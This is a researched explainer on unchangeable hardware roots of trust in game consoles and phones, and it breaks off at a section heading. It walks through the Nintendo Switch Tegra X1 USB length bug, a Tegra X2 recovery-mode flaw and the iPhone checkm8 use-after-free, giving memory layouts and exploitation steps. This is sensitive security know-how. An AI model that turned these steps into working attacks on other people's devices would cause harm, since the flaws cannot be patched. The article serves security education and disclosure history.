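# Unpatchable hardware roots of trust in game consoles and phones

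## What is a hardware root of trust, and why can part of it never be updated?

A hardware root of trust is the code and keys in a chip that a device trusts without checking, because nothing runs earlier that could check them. Game consoles and phones rely on one to control which software may run. When the device powers on, the processor first runs the boot ROM (read-only memory), a small program that the manufacturer built into the silicon. The boot ROM checks the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this procedure secure boot and the sequence of checks a chain of trust. Console makers use secure boot mainly to block pirated games and unlicensed software, while phone makers use it mainly to stop anyone from replacing the operating system with an altered one.

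Nobody can rewrite the boot ROM once the chip leaves the factory, so a mistake in it stays in every unit sold. Hackers found such mistakes in the Nintendo Switch and in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Sony lost control of the PlayStation 3 in a different way, when outsiders worked out the secret keys Sony used to sign its software.

### From power-on to the operating system

Each check in the chain relies on a digital signature. The vendor keeps a secret signing key, and the device holds the matching verification key, which is public. To sign a program, the vendor first computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the vendor pads the hash out to a large number *m* and computes *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n* (the remainder after dividing by *n*), where *d* is secret. The device uses the public numbers *n* and *e* to compute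 *s*^*e* mod *n*, which gives back *m*, and tests whether *m* fits the hash of the program it has just read. The scheme is secure only if *n* is hard to factor, because anyone who could factor it could work out *d*.

NVIDIA makes the Tegra X1, the main chip of the Switch. It gives a detailed account of the boot sequence for a later relative, the Xavier chip for cars, in NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*. With RSA signatures it runs like this:

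1. The boot ROM reads a small configuration table from storage. The table contains a copy of the verification key and a signature.
2. The boot ROM hashes this key and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, bits that the manufacturer can write once and never erase. The hash takes up 256 fuse bits, where the key itself would need 3,072.
3. If the key is genuine, the boot ROM uses it to verify the table's signature. After a failure it tries the spare copies of the table, up to 63 of them, and then gives up and enters a USB recovery mode.
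4. The boot ROM reads the boot loader, the next program in the chain, and verifies its signature with the same key. Here it has up to three spare copies to try.
5. The boot ROM copies the boot loader into memory, locks down security features, clears out leftover data and hands over control.
6. The boot loader write-protects the part of storage that holds itself and the operating system, then starts the validated operating system.

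The lock-down in step 5 deserves attention, because code that gets control before it can reach things that all later software cannot.

An iPhone follows the same pattern. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the boot ROM contains Apple's root public key and uses it to verify iBoot, the boot loader, which then verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system. Models with an A9 or earlier processor have one more small loader in between. Android phones commonly keep the first verification key in fuses, as *Keyless Entry* (2025) describes, and check every later image in turn. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) explains that each boot loader can carry the key for the next one. A vendor can therefore change those later keys with an ordinary update. It can also replace the later programs. MIT PDOS's *Case study* explains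 that the iPhone's boot ROM will run any new boot loader that Apple has signed, but no others.

### Why the first link cannot change

If a phone could update its boot ROM, some code would have to check that the update came from the vendor. That code would then be the root of trust, and if it could be updated too, something else would have to check its updates. The chain has to end at something that nobody can alter. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues weaknesses in software and hardware, recommends that chips support ROM patches, but acknowledges in *CWE-1310*, its entry on ROM code that cannot be patched, that some of the code that authenticates the patches "will always be 'not patchable.'"

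If the first link could be rewritten, anyone who rewrote it would also control the rest of the chain. MITRE's *CWE-1326* gives the example of a chip that keeps its boot code in flash memory, where an attacker with a flash programmer can replace it. Putting the code in ROM doesn't help if the verification key, or its hash, stays in flash, because the attacker can replace the key with their own and sign modified code to match. Some Android designs have a similar weakness later in the chain. *Keyless Entry* reports that vendors including NXP recommend storing the boot loader's lock state and a verification key in a protected area of the storage chip. An attacker who alters that area can unlock the boot loader or install a modified Android.

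Immutability guarantees that the boot ROM contains the code the maker put there, but not that the code is free of bugs. *PA-Boot* (2022), a paper on secure boot in machines with several processors, requires first-stage code to be trustworthy "or at worst buggy but non-malicious". That requirement is too weak for a device that an attacker can hold and plug into a computer, because a bug they can reach from outside gives them nearly as much control as malicious boot code would have.

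The MITRE catalogue rightly lists both a root of trust that can change and a ROM that cannot as weaknesses. Designers respond by making the unchangeable part small. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has a ROM that does minimal setup, authenticates a second stage and jumps to it. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the designers keep the ROM as simple as possible because they can never update it, and they put more of the work in the second stage, which they can update. Some chips also have patch fuses, which hold small corrections that the boot ROM applies to itself. Replacing the ROM code itself requires a silicon revision, a new version of the chip, which fixes only units made afterward.

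Because part of a hardware root of trust can never be updated, bugs in that part need to be found before the chip is made. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search three open-source root-of-trust projects written by security specialists, including OpenTitan. The projects' maintainers confirmed that 64 of the findings were previously unknown bugs that matter for security. Of these, 37 were in firmware that its makers can still update, and the other 27 were in five other codebases, including hardware designs.

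### What the maker fixes in the chip

| Fixed in the chip | Same in every unit? | Secret? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM code | Yes, within one silicon revision | Often hidden, but security should not depend on it | Starts the chain of trust |
| Verification key, or its hash | Usually, across a product | No | Checks the vendor's signatures |
| Shared decryption key | Yes, across a class of chips | Yes | Decrypts the vendor's software |
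| Per-device key | No | Yes | Ties data to a single unit |
| Settings fuses | Mostly | No | Record, for example, that secure boot is on |

Unlike verification keys, secret decryption keys let a chip read boot software that the vendor has encrypted so that outsiders cannot study it. Apple's version is the group ID (GID), which Apple defines as a key common to every processor in a class. Apple also puts a unique ID (UID), which differs in every device, inside the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the keys to user data.

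Once a bit in a settings fuse is set to 1, it can never go back to 0. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* gives the example of a fuse value of 1, which can become 3 or 5 but not 4. On the company's Jetson boards, burning one particular fuse blocks nearly all further fuse writing, so the manufacturer burns it last. On the Xavier, a manufacturer that forgets to turn on secure boot in the factory cannot turn it on later with an update.

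The signing key is not in the table. The vendor holds it, ideally in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer built to guard keys. A device only has to check signatures, not make them, and anyone who buys one has unlimited time to attack it. If devices contained the signing key, someone who extracted it from one unit could sign software for all of them. Keeping the key out of devices also protects the vendor from its suppliers. NVIDIA points out that companies can build devices in insecure factories because the private key never has to go there. Decryption keys cannot be protected this way because the chip has to contain them to use them.

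### Recovery mode

A boot ROM can start only what it finds in storage. A new board has empty storage, and an update that fails halfway can leave a phone with a boot loader that no longer passes the boot ROM's check. The boot ROM therefore has a recovery mode, in which it turns on the USB port and waits for a computer to send it software. On Tegra chips this mode is called RCM. The hacker group fail0verflow explains in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that RCM is meant for initially loading software and rescuing "bricked" devices. Apple's equivalent is DFU (Device Firmware Upgrade).

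Recovery mode (RCM) is designed to be easy to enter. According to *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Temkin's 2018 report on the Switch's boot ROM bug, a Tegra chip enters RCM if it finds no valid boot loader, if someone holds down the right buttons at power-on, or if running software has left a certain value in a power-management register before a restart. Finished consumer products also have this mode, but their boot ROM requires a valid signature on every recovery command.

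Before the boot ROM can check that signature, it has to set up a USB connection, answer the computer's routine queries and store the incoming message. Temkin found that the boot ROM on the vulnerable Tegra chips takes in a complete command and its attached program before verifying anything, so an unverified sender can fill a large stretch of memory. The usual defences are also missing. The processor can run data as if it were code, memory addresses are predictable, and no guard values reveal that someone has overwritten the boot ROM's working memory. Temkin supposes that the designers left out the guard values to limit complexity and save space.

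In *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*, Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues (2019) write that recovery mode was the only way they knew of to give the Switch's boot ROM input from outside the console, though someone who opens the case can also tamper with the storage. They chose the USB code as one of their first audit targets and found the bug while still building their analysis tools. Other devices have had flaws in similar USB code. Checkm8, the 2019 iPhone exploit, uses a bug in the USB code that handles DFU, according to the technical analysis on Habr, and Red Hot Cyber reports an unpatchable flaw in the USB recovery mode of the Tegra X2, the X1's successor.

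### Four ways a root of trust fails

A bug in the boot ROM's code can let an attacker take over the processor before any check has happened. The attacker can then load any software and skip every later check. Because the takeover also comes before the lock-down, the attacker can still read the keys in the fuses. fail0verflow could extract all of the Switch's secrets this way, including the boot ROM itself. Every unit with the same ROM has the same bug. The attacker still can't sign software, so an untouched console will reject anything the attacker writes.

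An attacker who extracts a burned-in secret, through a bug or a physical attack on the chip, gains only the access that secret provides. A per-device key gives access to one device. A shared decryption key lets people read the vendor's software for a whole class of chips and look for more bugs, but not make the chips accept altered versions. The damage is far greater if the vendor used one shared secret both to encrypt software and to authenticate it. MITRE's *TID-220* ("Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust") cites Siemens's S7-1500 industrial controllers, which all contain identical cryptographic material. An attacker can use the security chip from one controller to produce tampered firmware that another controller accepts.

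If outsiders recover the vendor's signing key, the boot ROM can run their software even when it works exactly as designed. They don't need a bug or a cable, and they can distribute the signed software as a file. The severity depends on which boot stage the key verifies. A vendor can replace the key for a later stage by updating the stage before it, but can't replace the key for the first check, which sits in ROM or fuses. Newer chips therefore carry spare keys. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor has 16 keys, of which the owner can revoke 15, and OpenTitan has four slots for each of two signature schemes. OpenTitan's designers concede that their spares protect only devices made after somebody has noticed the theft.

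Correct code can also misbehave if the processor is disturbed. In fault injection, or glitching, an attacker briefly disrupts the chip's voltage or clock so that the chip skips or garbles an instruction, perhaps the one that would have rejected a bad signature. This takes equipment and physical access, and it affects one unit at a time, but the information it yields can be used to attack many more. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues glitched a Tegra X1 development kit, which anyone could buy, to read out its boot ROM. In that code they found the bug that can be exploited over a USB cable on every Switch sold up to then.

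### Tethered and persistent control

A tethered exploit is one that someone must repeat from an external device at every boot. The recovery-mode attacks on the Switch and the iPhone are tethered because the attacker's code sits in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Writing an altered operating system to storage does not preserve control on its own, because the boot ROM's normal checks still work at the next ordinary start, and the boot chain stops at the altered part. Persistent control, which survives a restart, requires either a valid signature or another bug, in code that runs on every ordinary boot.

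The tether is less of an obstacle to people modifying their own device than to people attacking someone else's. A Switch owner who wants to run Linux needs a cable and a computer at each start, and can return to Nintendo's system by restarting normally. According to fail0verflow, the console's existing software cannot detect that this happened as long as the owner doesn't change the internal storage. In a December 2019 note for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion explain that an attacker using checkm8 on an iPhone must have the phone in hand, connected to a computer and in DFU mode, and that a reboot undoes any changes the attacker made to its software.

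## How did one unchecked length open the Nintendo Switch?

The boot ROM of the Tegra X1, the Switch's main chip, has a bug in the code that answers routine USB queries. A computer can request two bytes of information but set the reply length to as much as 65,535 bytes, which makes the boot ROM copy that many bytes over its own working memory. Katherine Temkin, a member of the hacking group ReSwitched, reported the bug to NVIDIA and named the exploit Fusée Gelée. fail0verflow wrote a separate exploit, ShofEL2, for the same bug. Vulnerability databases list the bug as CVE-2018-6242.

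### Getting a program into memory

A Tegra chip in recovery mode exchanges data with a computer over two USB channels. The bulk channel carries recovery commands and the programs attached to them. The control channel carries the standard queries that every USB device has to answer, such as requests for its status.

Temkin worked out the order of events by reverse-engineering a copy of the boot ROM. A recovery command is 680 bytes long, and its first four bytes give the combined length of the command and its program. The boot ROM checks that this length is neither too small nor too large for the available memory, receives that much data, and only then checks the signature.

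An attacker can announce the largest permitted length, send less than that, and stop. The boot ROM then holds a large block of the attacker's data while it waits for the rest. Because the rest never arrives, the boot ROM never checks the signature, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one.

While it waits, the boot ROM keeps responding to queries on the control channel. Temkin noticed a flaw that can make the boot ROM use a single buffer for both channels at once. This can disrupt the recovery process but poses no security risk, since the data on both channels is unverified anyway. The serious bug is in how the boot ROM prepares its responses.

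### The missing check

Every control query contains a 16-bit field for the maximum amount of data the computer will accept, which can be up to 65,535 bytes. Under the USB standard, a device should return the requested amount or all the data it has, whichever is less.

The boot ROM follows this rule for most queries. If the computer asks for the status of the whole device, the boot ROM sets the size of the answer to two bytes. The computer can also ask for the status of a single endpoint, which is one end of a USB channel. That answer should also be two bytes long, but the boot ROM sets its size to whatever length the computer requested. Temkin found the same mistake in the code for two other queries, about the device's configuration and its interface.

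The code compares the two lengths before it transmits the answer and picks the smaller, but by then it has already made the copy. Comparing them earlier wouldn't help, because in the faulty cases both lengths are the number the computer supplied.

### The memory arithmetic

A long copy is so harmful because of how the X1 chip's memory is laid out. The layout is as follows, with addresses in hexadecimal (0x1000 is 4,096).

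| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0x40005000 | Lower USB buffer |
| 0x40009000 | Upper USB buffer |
| Directly below 0x40010000 | The stack |
| 0x40010000 and up | The program that the computer is sending, up to 196,608 bytes |

The stack is the area where the processor keeps the temporary data of the functions it is running. One piece of that data is the two-byte status value. To answer a status query, the boot ROM copies this value from the stack into one of the two USB buffers, from which the USB hardware sends it out. A copy of two bytes fits easily. A much longer copy runs past the end of the buffer and continues toward higher addresses, where it eventually reaches the stack. Measured from the start of the upper buffer, the distance to the end of the stack is

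0x40010000 − 0x40009000 = 0x7000 = 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 bytes.

The distance from the lower buffer to the end of the stack is 0xB000, or 45,056 bytes. The upper buffer is closer, and both distances are well within the limit of 65,535 bytes, so the attacker can overwrite the entire stack from either buffer. The boot ROM switches buffers after every transfer, so the attacker can choose one by sending an extra block of data if necessary. Temkin's exploit uses the upper buffer because the copy is shorter.

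The attacker has chosen nearly all of the copied bytes; random ones would merely crash the chip. The copy starts reading at the status value, inside the stack, and soon passes 0x40010000 and enters the attacker's program. If the status value is *d* bytes below that address, the top of the stack receives data from about 28,672 − *d* bytes into the program. An attacker who knows the layout can therefore decide in advance what the stack will contain.

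When one function calls another, the processor stores a return address on the stack, which is the place to resume when the second function ends. The long copy overwrites these addresses with ones the attacker chose. When a function ends, the processor reads a false return address and jumps to the attacker's program, which is already in memory. The position of the return addresses varies across the Tegra series, so Temkin's exploit fills the whole area with copies of one address.

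### Defences that could have stopped it

Each of the defences missing from this boot ROM would have made the attack harder. With a stack canary, a guard value next to a return address, the boot ROM could have detected that the long copy had changed the value and halted. Memory protection would have kept the processor from running received data as code. Attackers can sometimes get around this by chaining fragments of code already on the chip, but they first have to obtain and study the boot ROM. Address randomisation would have forced them to guess where their program was. Without it, all X1 chips with the same boot ROM share one memory layout, so an exploit that works on one Switch works on the others.

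Temkin's recommended fix, correctly limiting the length of the answer in every case, is simpler than any of these. NVIDIA could do this for chips it had not yet sold, but not for Switches already in people's homes, because the factory had closed off access to the chip's patch fuses before the consoles shipped.

### Control before the lock-down

The boot ROM runs on a small helper processor that NVIDIA calls the Boot and Power Management Processor. The attack makes this processor jump to the attacker's program while the recovery code is still running, so it skips the step that normally blocks access to the fuses and the boot ROM's own code.

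Besides reading these secrets, the attacker can start the main processor with their own code. That code can run as the secure monitor, the chip's highest privilege level, above the operating system's kernel. Temkin published a small demonstration program that displays information from the fuses and the protected part of the boot ROM on the Switch's screen.

The same access can rescue a broken device. NVIDIA's SHIELD TV, a streaming box from 2015, also has a Tegra X1, and in recovery mode it accepts only commands signed by the manufacturer. Lu (2022) explains in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* that officially only NVIDIA's factories can therefore revive a unit whose software no longer starts. Lu used the boot ROM exploit to revive one at home.

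### What the attack required

Using the exploit requires putting the Switch into recovery mode and connecting it to a computer. The first step seems to have been harder. A Tegra chip enters recovery mode when a particular combination of buttons is held at power-on, including one called Home, but the Home button on the Switch's controllers doesn't count. fail0verflow found that the Home signal goes to pin 10, the rearmost contact on the rail where the right-hand controller slides in. Connecting this pin to a screw on the rail with a piece of wire has the same effect as pressing the button. Another option was to open the console and unplug its storage module, which leaves the chip with nothing to start and makes it enter recovery mode automatically.

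The second part requires a USB cable and a computer that can send very long control requests, which many operating systems don't allow. Temkin's program worked on macOS and on Linux machines with a USB 3 port. Windows would have needed a custom driver.

ShofEL2 used this opening to run Linux. The exploit places a loader of about 2.5 kilobytes in the chip's memory. The loader then uses the same USB connection to the computer to fetch the remaining boot software needed to start a Linux kernel. All of this software is open source except a program that configures the memory chips for full speed, which fail0verflow took from Google's Pixel C tablet software. Linux still runs without that program, but with very slow memory.

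Running custom software at this level can damage the hardware. According to Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable*, fail0verflow warned users that software controls all the console's voltages, and said it had temporarily damaged a screen by powering it up in the wrong order.

Like other recovery-mode exploits, this one is tethered. The console's own software cannot detect it, because the attack runs before that software loads and leaves no trace in the internal storage. An owner can keep the Linux system on a memory card instead. According to Packet Storm's article, Nintendo might still recognise altered consoles when they connect to its servers, and ban them.

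### A race to publish

Many people had found the bug before it became public. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a list kept by Switch hackers, dates the discovery to January 2018. It credits fail0verflow and a hacker known as shuffle2 with the original find, and lists Temkin's team, naehrwert, hexkyz, st4rk with two collaborators, and "many others" as independent finders. On the day the exploit came out, another Switch hacker, smealum, said that "seemingly everyone had everything for months".

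Packet Storm's article suggests that hackers already had this kind of access in September 2017, when they worked out how to unlock a game hidden on every Switch. They may have used a different bug. Switchbrew lists a second boot ROM flaw, in the code that restores memory settings when the chip wakes from sleep, and credits its 2017 discovery to "everyone". This flaw is less useful than the USB bug because an attacker must already control certain power-management registers to exploit it. fail0verflow wrote that the Tegra boot ROM contains many bugs, several of which more than one person has found.

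The finders disagreed about how long to keep the bug secret. fail0verflow reported it to Google, since many Android devices use Tegra chips, and set a 90-day deadline, which would have ended on April 25, 2018. The group was wary of publishing at all because people had used exploits for earlier consoles mainly for piracy rather than homebrew, software that hobbyists write without the vendor's approval. Temkin reported the bug to NVIDIA and planned to publish on June 15, or sooner if another group released an exploit.

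Both had reason to expect a third party to act. Team Xecuter, which sold products for modifying consoles, had announced a modchip for the Switch, an add-on that would let buyers run unauthorised software. Temkin objected to the group's open support for piracy and its wish to profit from keeping a vulnerability secret. Temkin wrote of being happy to reduce the group's profits in a FAQ quoted by Kotaku Australia (2018).

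fail0verflow says someone else published the bug two days before the group's deadline. According to nswitchnews' *the day flood gates opened for nintendo* (2018), an anonymous person posted a copy of the Tegra boot ROM around April 23. The difference matters little in practice, because anyone with a copy of the boot ROM could look for the bug, and fail0verflow considered it "so obvious" that its release was inevitable.

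Temkin released the full report and a working exploit at once. In an email quoted in The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), Temkin explained that the agreement with NVIDIA allowed this as soon as another research group disclosed the vulnerability. fail0verflow first announced it would wait but then also released ShofEL2 before the 90 days were up. By then Nintendo had shipped more than 14.8 million consoles, apparently all of them vulnerable.

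A disclosure deadline normally gives the vendor time to send out a fix before attackers learn of the problem. Nobody could send a fix to these consoles, so the delay was less useful, though it gave NVIDIA time to warn the companies that used its chips and to correct chips it had not yet made. But the delay also kept knowledge of the flaw among the people who already had it, including a group that intended to sell it. Temkin told The Register that once someone has shared an unpatchable exploit, even in underground circles, malicious people can build on it, and that the public is better off knowing the details.

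That argument is stronger for companies that put Tegra chips in their own equipment, because they can restrict physical access to the USB ports. An ordinary Switch owner could do little with the information except exploit the bug, and Temkin's advice that consumers move to other devices where possible did not help Nintendo much. Releasing working code also helped pirates, as fail0verflow had feared. But it seems unlikely that silence until June would have prevented this, since many people already knew about the bug and Team Xecuter was close to selling its product.

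Temkin's FAQ describes the boot ROM's immutability as good for security, even though it leaves every affected Switch permanently open to the exploit. Temkin did not conclude that NVIDIA should have made the boot ROM easier to change.

The official severity rating understates how much the bug mattered to Nintendo. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6242* (2018), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, lists a score of 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. This base score doesn't account for whether a fix exists, and it is lower because the attack requires physical access. That reduction is reasonable when the attacker is a stranger who must first get hold of someone's device, but the person trying to break a console's protection is usually its owner, who already has the device and as much time as they like.

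### The Tegra X2 had a bug of its own

The next chip in the series, the Tegra X2, looked safe in 2018. It came out in 2016, and the official description of CVE-2018-6242 covers only chips released before that year. Switchbrew's editors note that NVIDIA had fixed the bug in the X2 independently. Temkin hoped that a forthcoming revision of the Switch's chip would be immune too.

The X2 was immune only to that bug. Katze (2025) presented another in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk given on December 29, 2025, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. This bug is also in the boot ROM's USB recovery mode. It affects every Tegra X2, and no update can remove it.

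Elise Amber Katze's attack on NVIDIA's chip began as an attempt to keep a headset usable. In mid-2024 a friend mentioned that Magic Leap was turning off the activation servers for its first mixed-reality headset, the Magic Leap One, which would be close to useless without them. Katze thought it wrong for a company to turn working devices into waste, so Katze got hold of a headset and looked for a way to run other software on it.

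The search began in the headset's boot loader, which supports Fastboot, a protocol for installing system software over USB. Magic Leap had adapted its version from code that NVIDIA lets outsiders read. Katze found a mistake in the part of NVIDIA's code that unpacks sparse images, a compact file format that leaves out empty stretches of a disk, and then exploited Magic Leap's modified version blind. *ml1hax*, the code repository published by EliseZeroTwo, describes the result as smashing the stack, the same general kind of damage as in the Switch attack, though at a later stage of the boot process.

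A second boot loader bug made the control persistent. Before starting the kernel, the boot loader reads a device tree, a file that describes the hardware to the kernel. If the file is too large, it overwrites the boot loader in memory as it loads. Someone who puts such a file in storage gets control at every start without attaching a computer again.

Katze's headset now ran other code at every start, but a vendor can repair a boot loader, and the boot ROM beneath it was still unexplored. To read the boot ROM, Katze used fault injection on an X2 development kit, as Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues had done with the X1. Like them, Katze found a bug in the recovery mode.

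The X2's bug was considerably harder to exploit than the X1's. On the X1, the processor itself does the long copy and writes directly over its own stack. The X2 bug let Katze access memory only through the USB controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from the USB port. Such a controller may not be able to reach everything the processor can. Katze tried several approaches that failed before running code at the highest privilege level.

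The exploit also works on computers that Tesla built for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Kuehnapfel's *Glitching AP4*, Tesla used NVIDIA's Parker chip, also called the X2, in the hardware versions it introduced in 2016 and 2017. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) puts the number of devices at risk in the millions, but an attacker would need physical access to each device's USB port.

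Physical access is a more serious concern in a car than in a game console, since a mechanic or a previous owner may have had it. A recovery-mode exploit alone would leave nothing behind after a restart. However, Katze writes in the repository's notes that there is a decent chance the device-tree bug would also let changes survive a restart on the Autopilot units of some cars. If so, someone with brief access to the computer could leave behind altered software that starts by itself. Tesla could fix the device-tree bug by updating the boot loader, but the boot ROM bug will remain in these units for as long as they are in use. Tesla switched to chips of its own design with the hardware it introduced in 2019.

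## How was the iPhone's boot ROM broken twice?

Apple's boot ROM failed in the same place as NVIDIA's, in the USB code for recovery mode, which Apple calls DFU. Hackers have published two exploits for Apple's boot ROM since 2019. Together they work on every iPhone chip generation from the A5 to the A13, and no update can fix phones with those chips.

On September 27, 2019, a hacker known as axi0mX released checkm8, which exploits the bug CVE-2019-8900. It works on the A5 through the A11, the chips in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X. Hatleback and colleagues also list certain models of iPad, Apple Watch, iPod Touch and Apple TV as affected. On June 18, 2026, the security company Paradigm Shift released a second exploit, usbliter8, with a technical account, *Introducing usbliter8* (2026). It works on the A12 and A13 and on two Apple Watch chips, the S4 and S5.

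checkm8 relies on mistakes in Apple's own code. usbliter8 relies on a mistake in the chip's USB controller, which Synopsys designed, and on a setting in Apple's code that left memory open to that controller.

Before checkm8, public boot ROM exploits for the iPhone had become rare. George Hotz found one in 2010 that worked on the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4, according to *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) by the security company Trail of Bits. axi0mX published another in 2017, but only for the iPhone 3GS, which was long obsolete. In the years between, people who wanted to jailbreak an iPhone (remove Apple's restrictions on what it can run) had to attack the operating system after it had started, using bugs that Apple could fix in its next update.

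### A fix that gave the flaw away

axi0mX found the checkm8 bug by studying a repair. Apple's boot ROM is a cut-down version of iBoot, the boot loader, and the analysis on Habr explains that the two share most of their system and library code, including the code for USB. Apple can update iBoot. In the summer of 2018, in test releases of iOS 12, it corrected a serious mistake in iBoot's USB code. axi0mX compared iBoot before and after the change and saw what Apple had fixed. The boot ROMs of phones already sold had the same mistake, and there it would stay.

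Security researchers call this technique patch diffing. A vendor may say little about a security fix, but it has to send customers the corrected program, and anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. This usually helps attackers for a few weeks or months, against people who have not yet installed the update, but a boot ROM can't be updated, so devices with the old version stay vulnerable.

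In posts quoted in The Register's *Got a pre-A12 iPhone?* (2019), axi0mX was sure that many other researchers had seen the patch and thought at least a couple had probably built a working exploit from it. axi0mX wrote that the patch was easy to find but the bug was hard to exploit on most devices. Outsiders could also study the shared code using the source code of iBoot and the boot ROM, which had leaked in February 2018.

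On the day of the release, a hacker called littlelailo announced that they had found the bug independently in March. Their technical note, *Apple Bootrom Bug*, is dated May 31, 2019, and a copy from 2022 survives. The note describes the same mistake and reports it in every Apple boot ROM littlelailo had looked at. Some people therefore call the bug Apollo or Moonshine, which are littlelailo's names for it.

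Apple's 2018 fix to iBoot pointed researchers to the boot ROMs of older phones. Without the fix, every phone would have kept a serious bug, including new models whose boot ROM was sound. Fixing it seems the better choice, since littlelailo's find suggests that the bug would not have stayed secret for long anyway.

When a boot ROM and a boot loader share code, engineers write and test the USB code only once, and the version in regular use exposes mistakes that a seldom-used recovery mode would hide. But once the chips are on sale, every security fix to the shared code may also publicly reveal a permanent flaw. A vendor that shares code should check each fix against all the ROMs it has shipped, and assume that other people are doing the same.

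### A pointer to memory the boot ROM has given up

The bug is in how the boot ROM handles an upload that never finishes. When DFU starts, the boot ROM turns on its USB code and reserves a 2,048-byte buffer for incoming data. To send software, a computer first sends a setup packet, an 8-byte message that gives the type of request and the amount of data to follow. The boot ROM checks that this amount fits into the buffer, so it avoids the flaw that was exploited on the Switch. It then records the buffer's address in a global variable, which keeps its value until some code changes it.

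The data arrives in small packets, and the boot ROM copies each one to the recorded address. After the last packet it moves the complete upload to another area of memory and clears its records. An attacker makes sure that this last step never happens:

1. The computer announces an upload. The boot ROM records the buffer's address and waits for the data.
2. The computer breaks off the transfer and makes the phone leave DFU.
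3. The boot ROM turns off its USB code and frees the buffer, which means that other parts of the program may now use that memory. The recorded address stays as it was.
4. The boot ROM has received no valid software to start, so it enters DFU again and reserves a new buffer.
5. The computer sends data as though the old upload were still going on. The boot ROM writes this data to the old address.

Programmers call this a use-after-free, because the program keeps using memory it has already freed. The slides for Todesco's conference talk on the exploit, *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates* (2019), trace the bug to the boot ROM's failure to set the recorded address to zero when it frees the buffer.

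Breaking off a transfer at the right moment takes some effort, because the USB software on an ordinary computer is written to complete transfers. littlelailo and another hacker, Siguza, used an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, with an add-on that gave them full control over the USB connection. axi0mX did it on macOS by starting a transfer with an extremely short time limit, so that the system sometimes cancelled it partway through. This depends on luck, but the program can keep retrying. This approach made checkm8 usable by far more people, since on most of the affected devices it needs only a computer and a cable.

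### Why checkm8 needed a second bug

On most iPhones, the five steps above would have no visible effect. The buffer is in the heap, where a program gets memory as it needs it and returns it afterward. The boot ROM is a small program that does the same things in the same order whenever DFU starts, so the new buffer ends up exactly where the old one was, and the outdated address is still correct. To exploit the bug, the attacker has to change the heap's layout the second time.

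When the boot ROM needs memory, it uses the smallest free gap that is large enough. An attacker who could leave a gap of the right size in the heap could make some allocations land there, which would change where later allocations go. But the boot ROM frees its USB memory when it leaves DFU, which would normally remove any gap along with whatever surrounded it.

A memory leak solves this problem for the attacker. The boot ROM creates a 48-byte request object for each request that the phone has to answer. Some answers must end with an empty packet, for which the boot ROM creates another request object. If the USB code is shutting down at that moment, the boot ROM never sends or frees that object, so it stays in the heap through the next start of DFU. On many chips, only requests of certain lengths cause the leak, so the attacker can choose which requests leave an object behind.

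The Habr analysis includes a simulation of the iPhone 7's heap that shows how little has to move. Two leaked objects enclose a gap of 896 bytes. When DFU starts again, the first things the boot ROM stores are short texts that identify the phone, such as its manufacturer and serial number. Four of them fill the gap exactly. In the previous round they had been at the bottom of the heap, so everything stored after them now moves down by 896 bytes, including the new buffer. That buffer is 2,048 bytes long, so it covers only the first

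2,048 − 896 = 1,152 bytes

of the space that the old buffer occupied. The boot ROM puts other things in the remainder. A new request object, for instance, begins 1,472 bytes from the old buffer's start. Data that the boot ROM writes through the outdated address can now reach this object.

Todesco describes a different leak on the A8 and A9, which littlelailo and Siguza studied. Each time DFU aborts, the boot ROM fails to free the record of a task, one of the small jobs that share the processor's time. That alone shifts the heap, and the misdirected data lands on the record of the task that handles USB. The attacker can then add a false task to the list of jobs waiting to run, and wait for the boot ROM to run it. On the A7, every pending request leaks, so the attacker cannot choose which ones do, and instead fills almost the whole heap, leaving one gap the size of the buffer.

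This explains why axi0mX called the patch easy to find and the bug hard to exploit. It also shows that exploiting a serious bug can depend on another that looks harmless. Here that was a 48-byte leak in a program that runs for a few minutes, which would usually be a low priority to fix.

### From a false record to a running program

Each request object contains two addresses useful to an attacker: the address of the callback, which is the function the boot ROM should call when the request is finished, and the address of the next object in the queue. The misdirected data overwrites both. When the USB connection resets, the boot ROM goes through the queue, cancelling each unfinished request and calling its callback. After the first object, it follows the attacker's pointer and continues through a queue of false objects. The attacker has uploaded these in the ordinary way to the memory area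 that Apple's source code calls "INSECURE_MEMORY".

The iPhone's boot ROM, unlike the Switch's, doesn't let the processor run received data as code, so the false callbacks point to code already in the boot ROM. One piece of this code reads a function's address and a value from the object, then calls the function with that value. Each false object therefore lets the attacker make one function call of their choice.

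The iPhone 7 has a rule against running writable memory, which makes the exploit longer, with a chain of ten links. These links switch the processor to a memory map that the attacker has supplied, in which the uploaded data counts as executable. They then turn off the rule, restore the original map and jump to the attacker's program.

The attacker's program then repairs the parts of the heap that the attack damaged, so the phone can keep communicating with the computer. It adds a marker to the serial number the phone reports over USB, so the user can tell the exploit worked. It also adds USB commands for reading and writing memory and for running functions. axi0mX explained that researchers could use these commands to copy out the boot ROM, use the phone's encryption hardware to decrypt Apple's boot software, and switch on a debugging interface that Apple disables on phones it sells.

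### Carrying control up to the kernel

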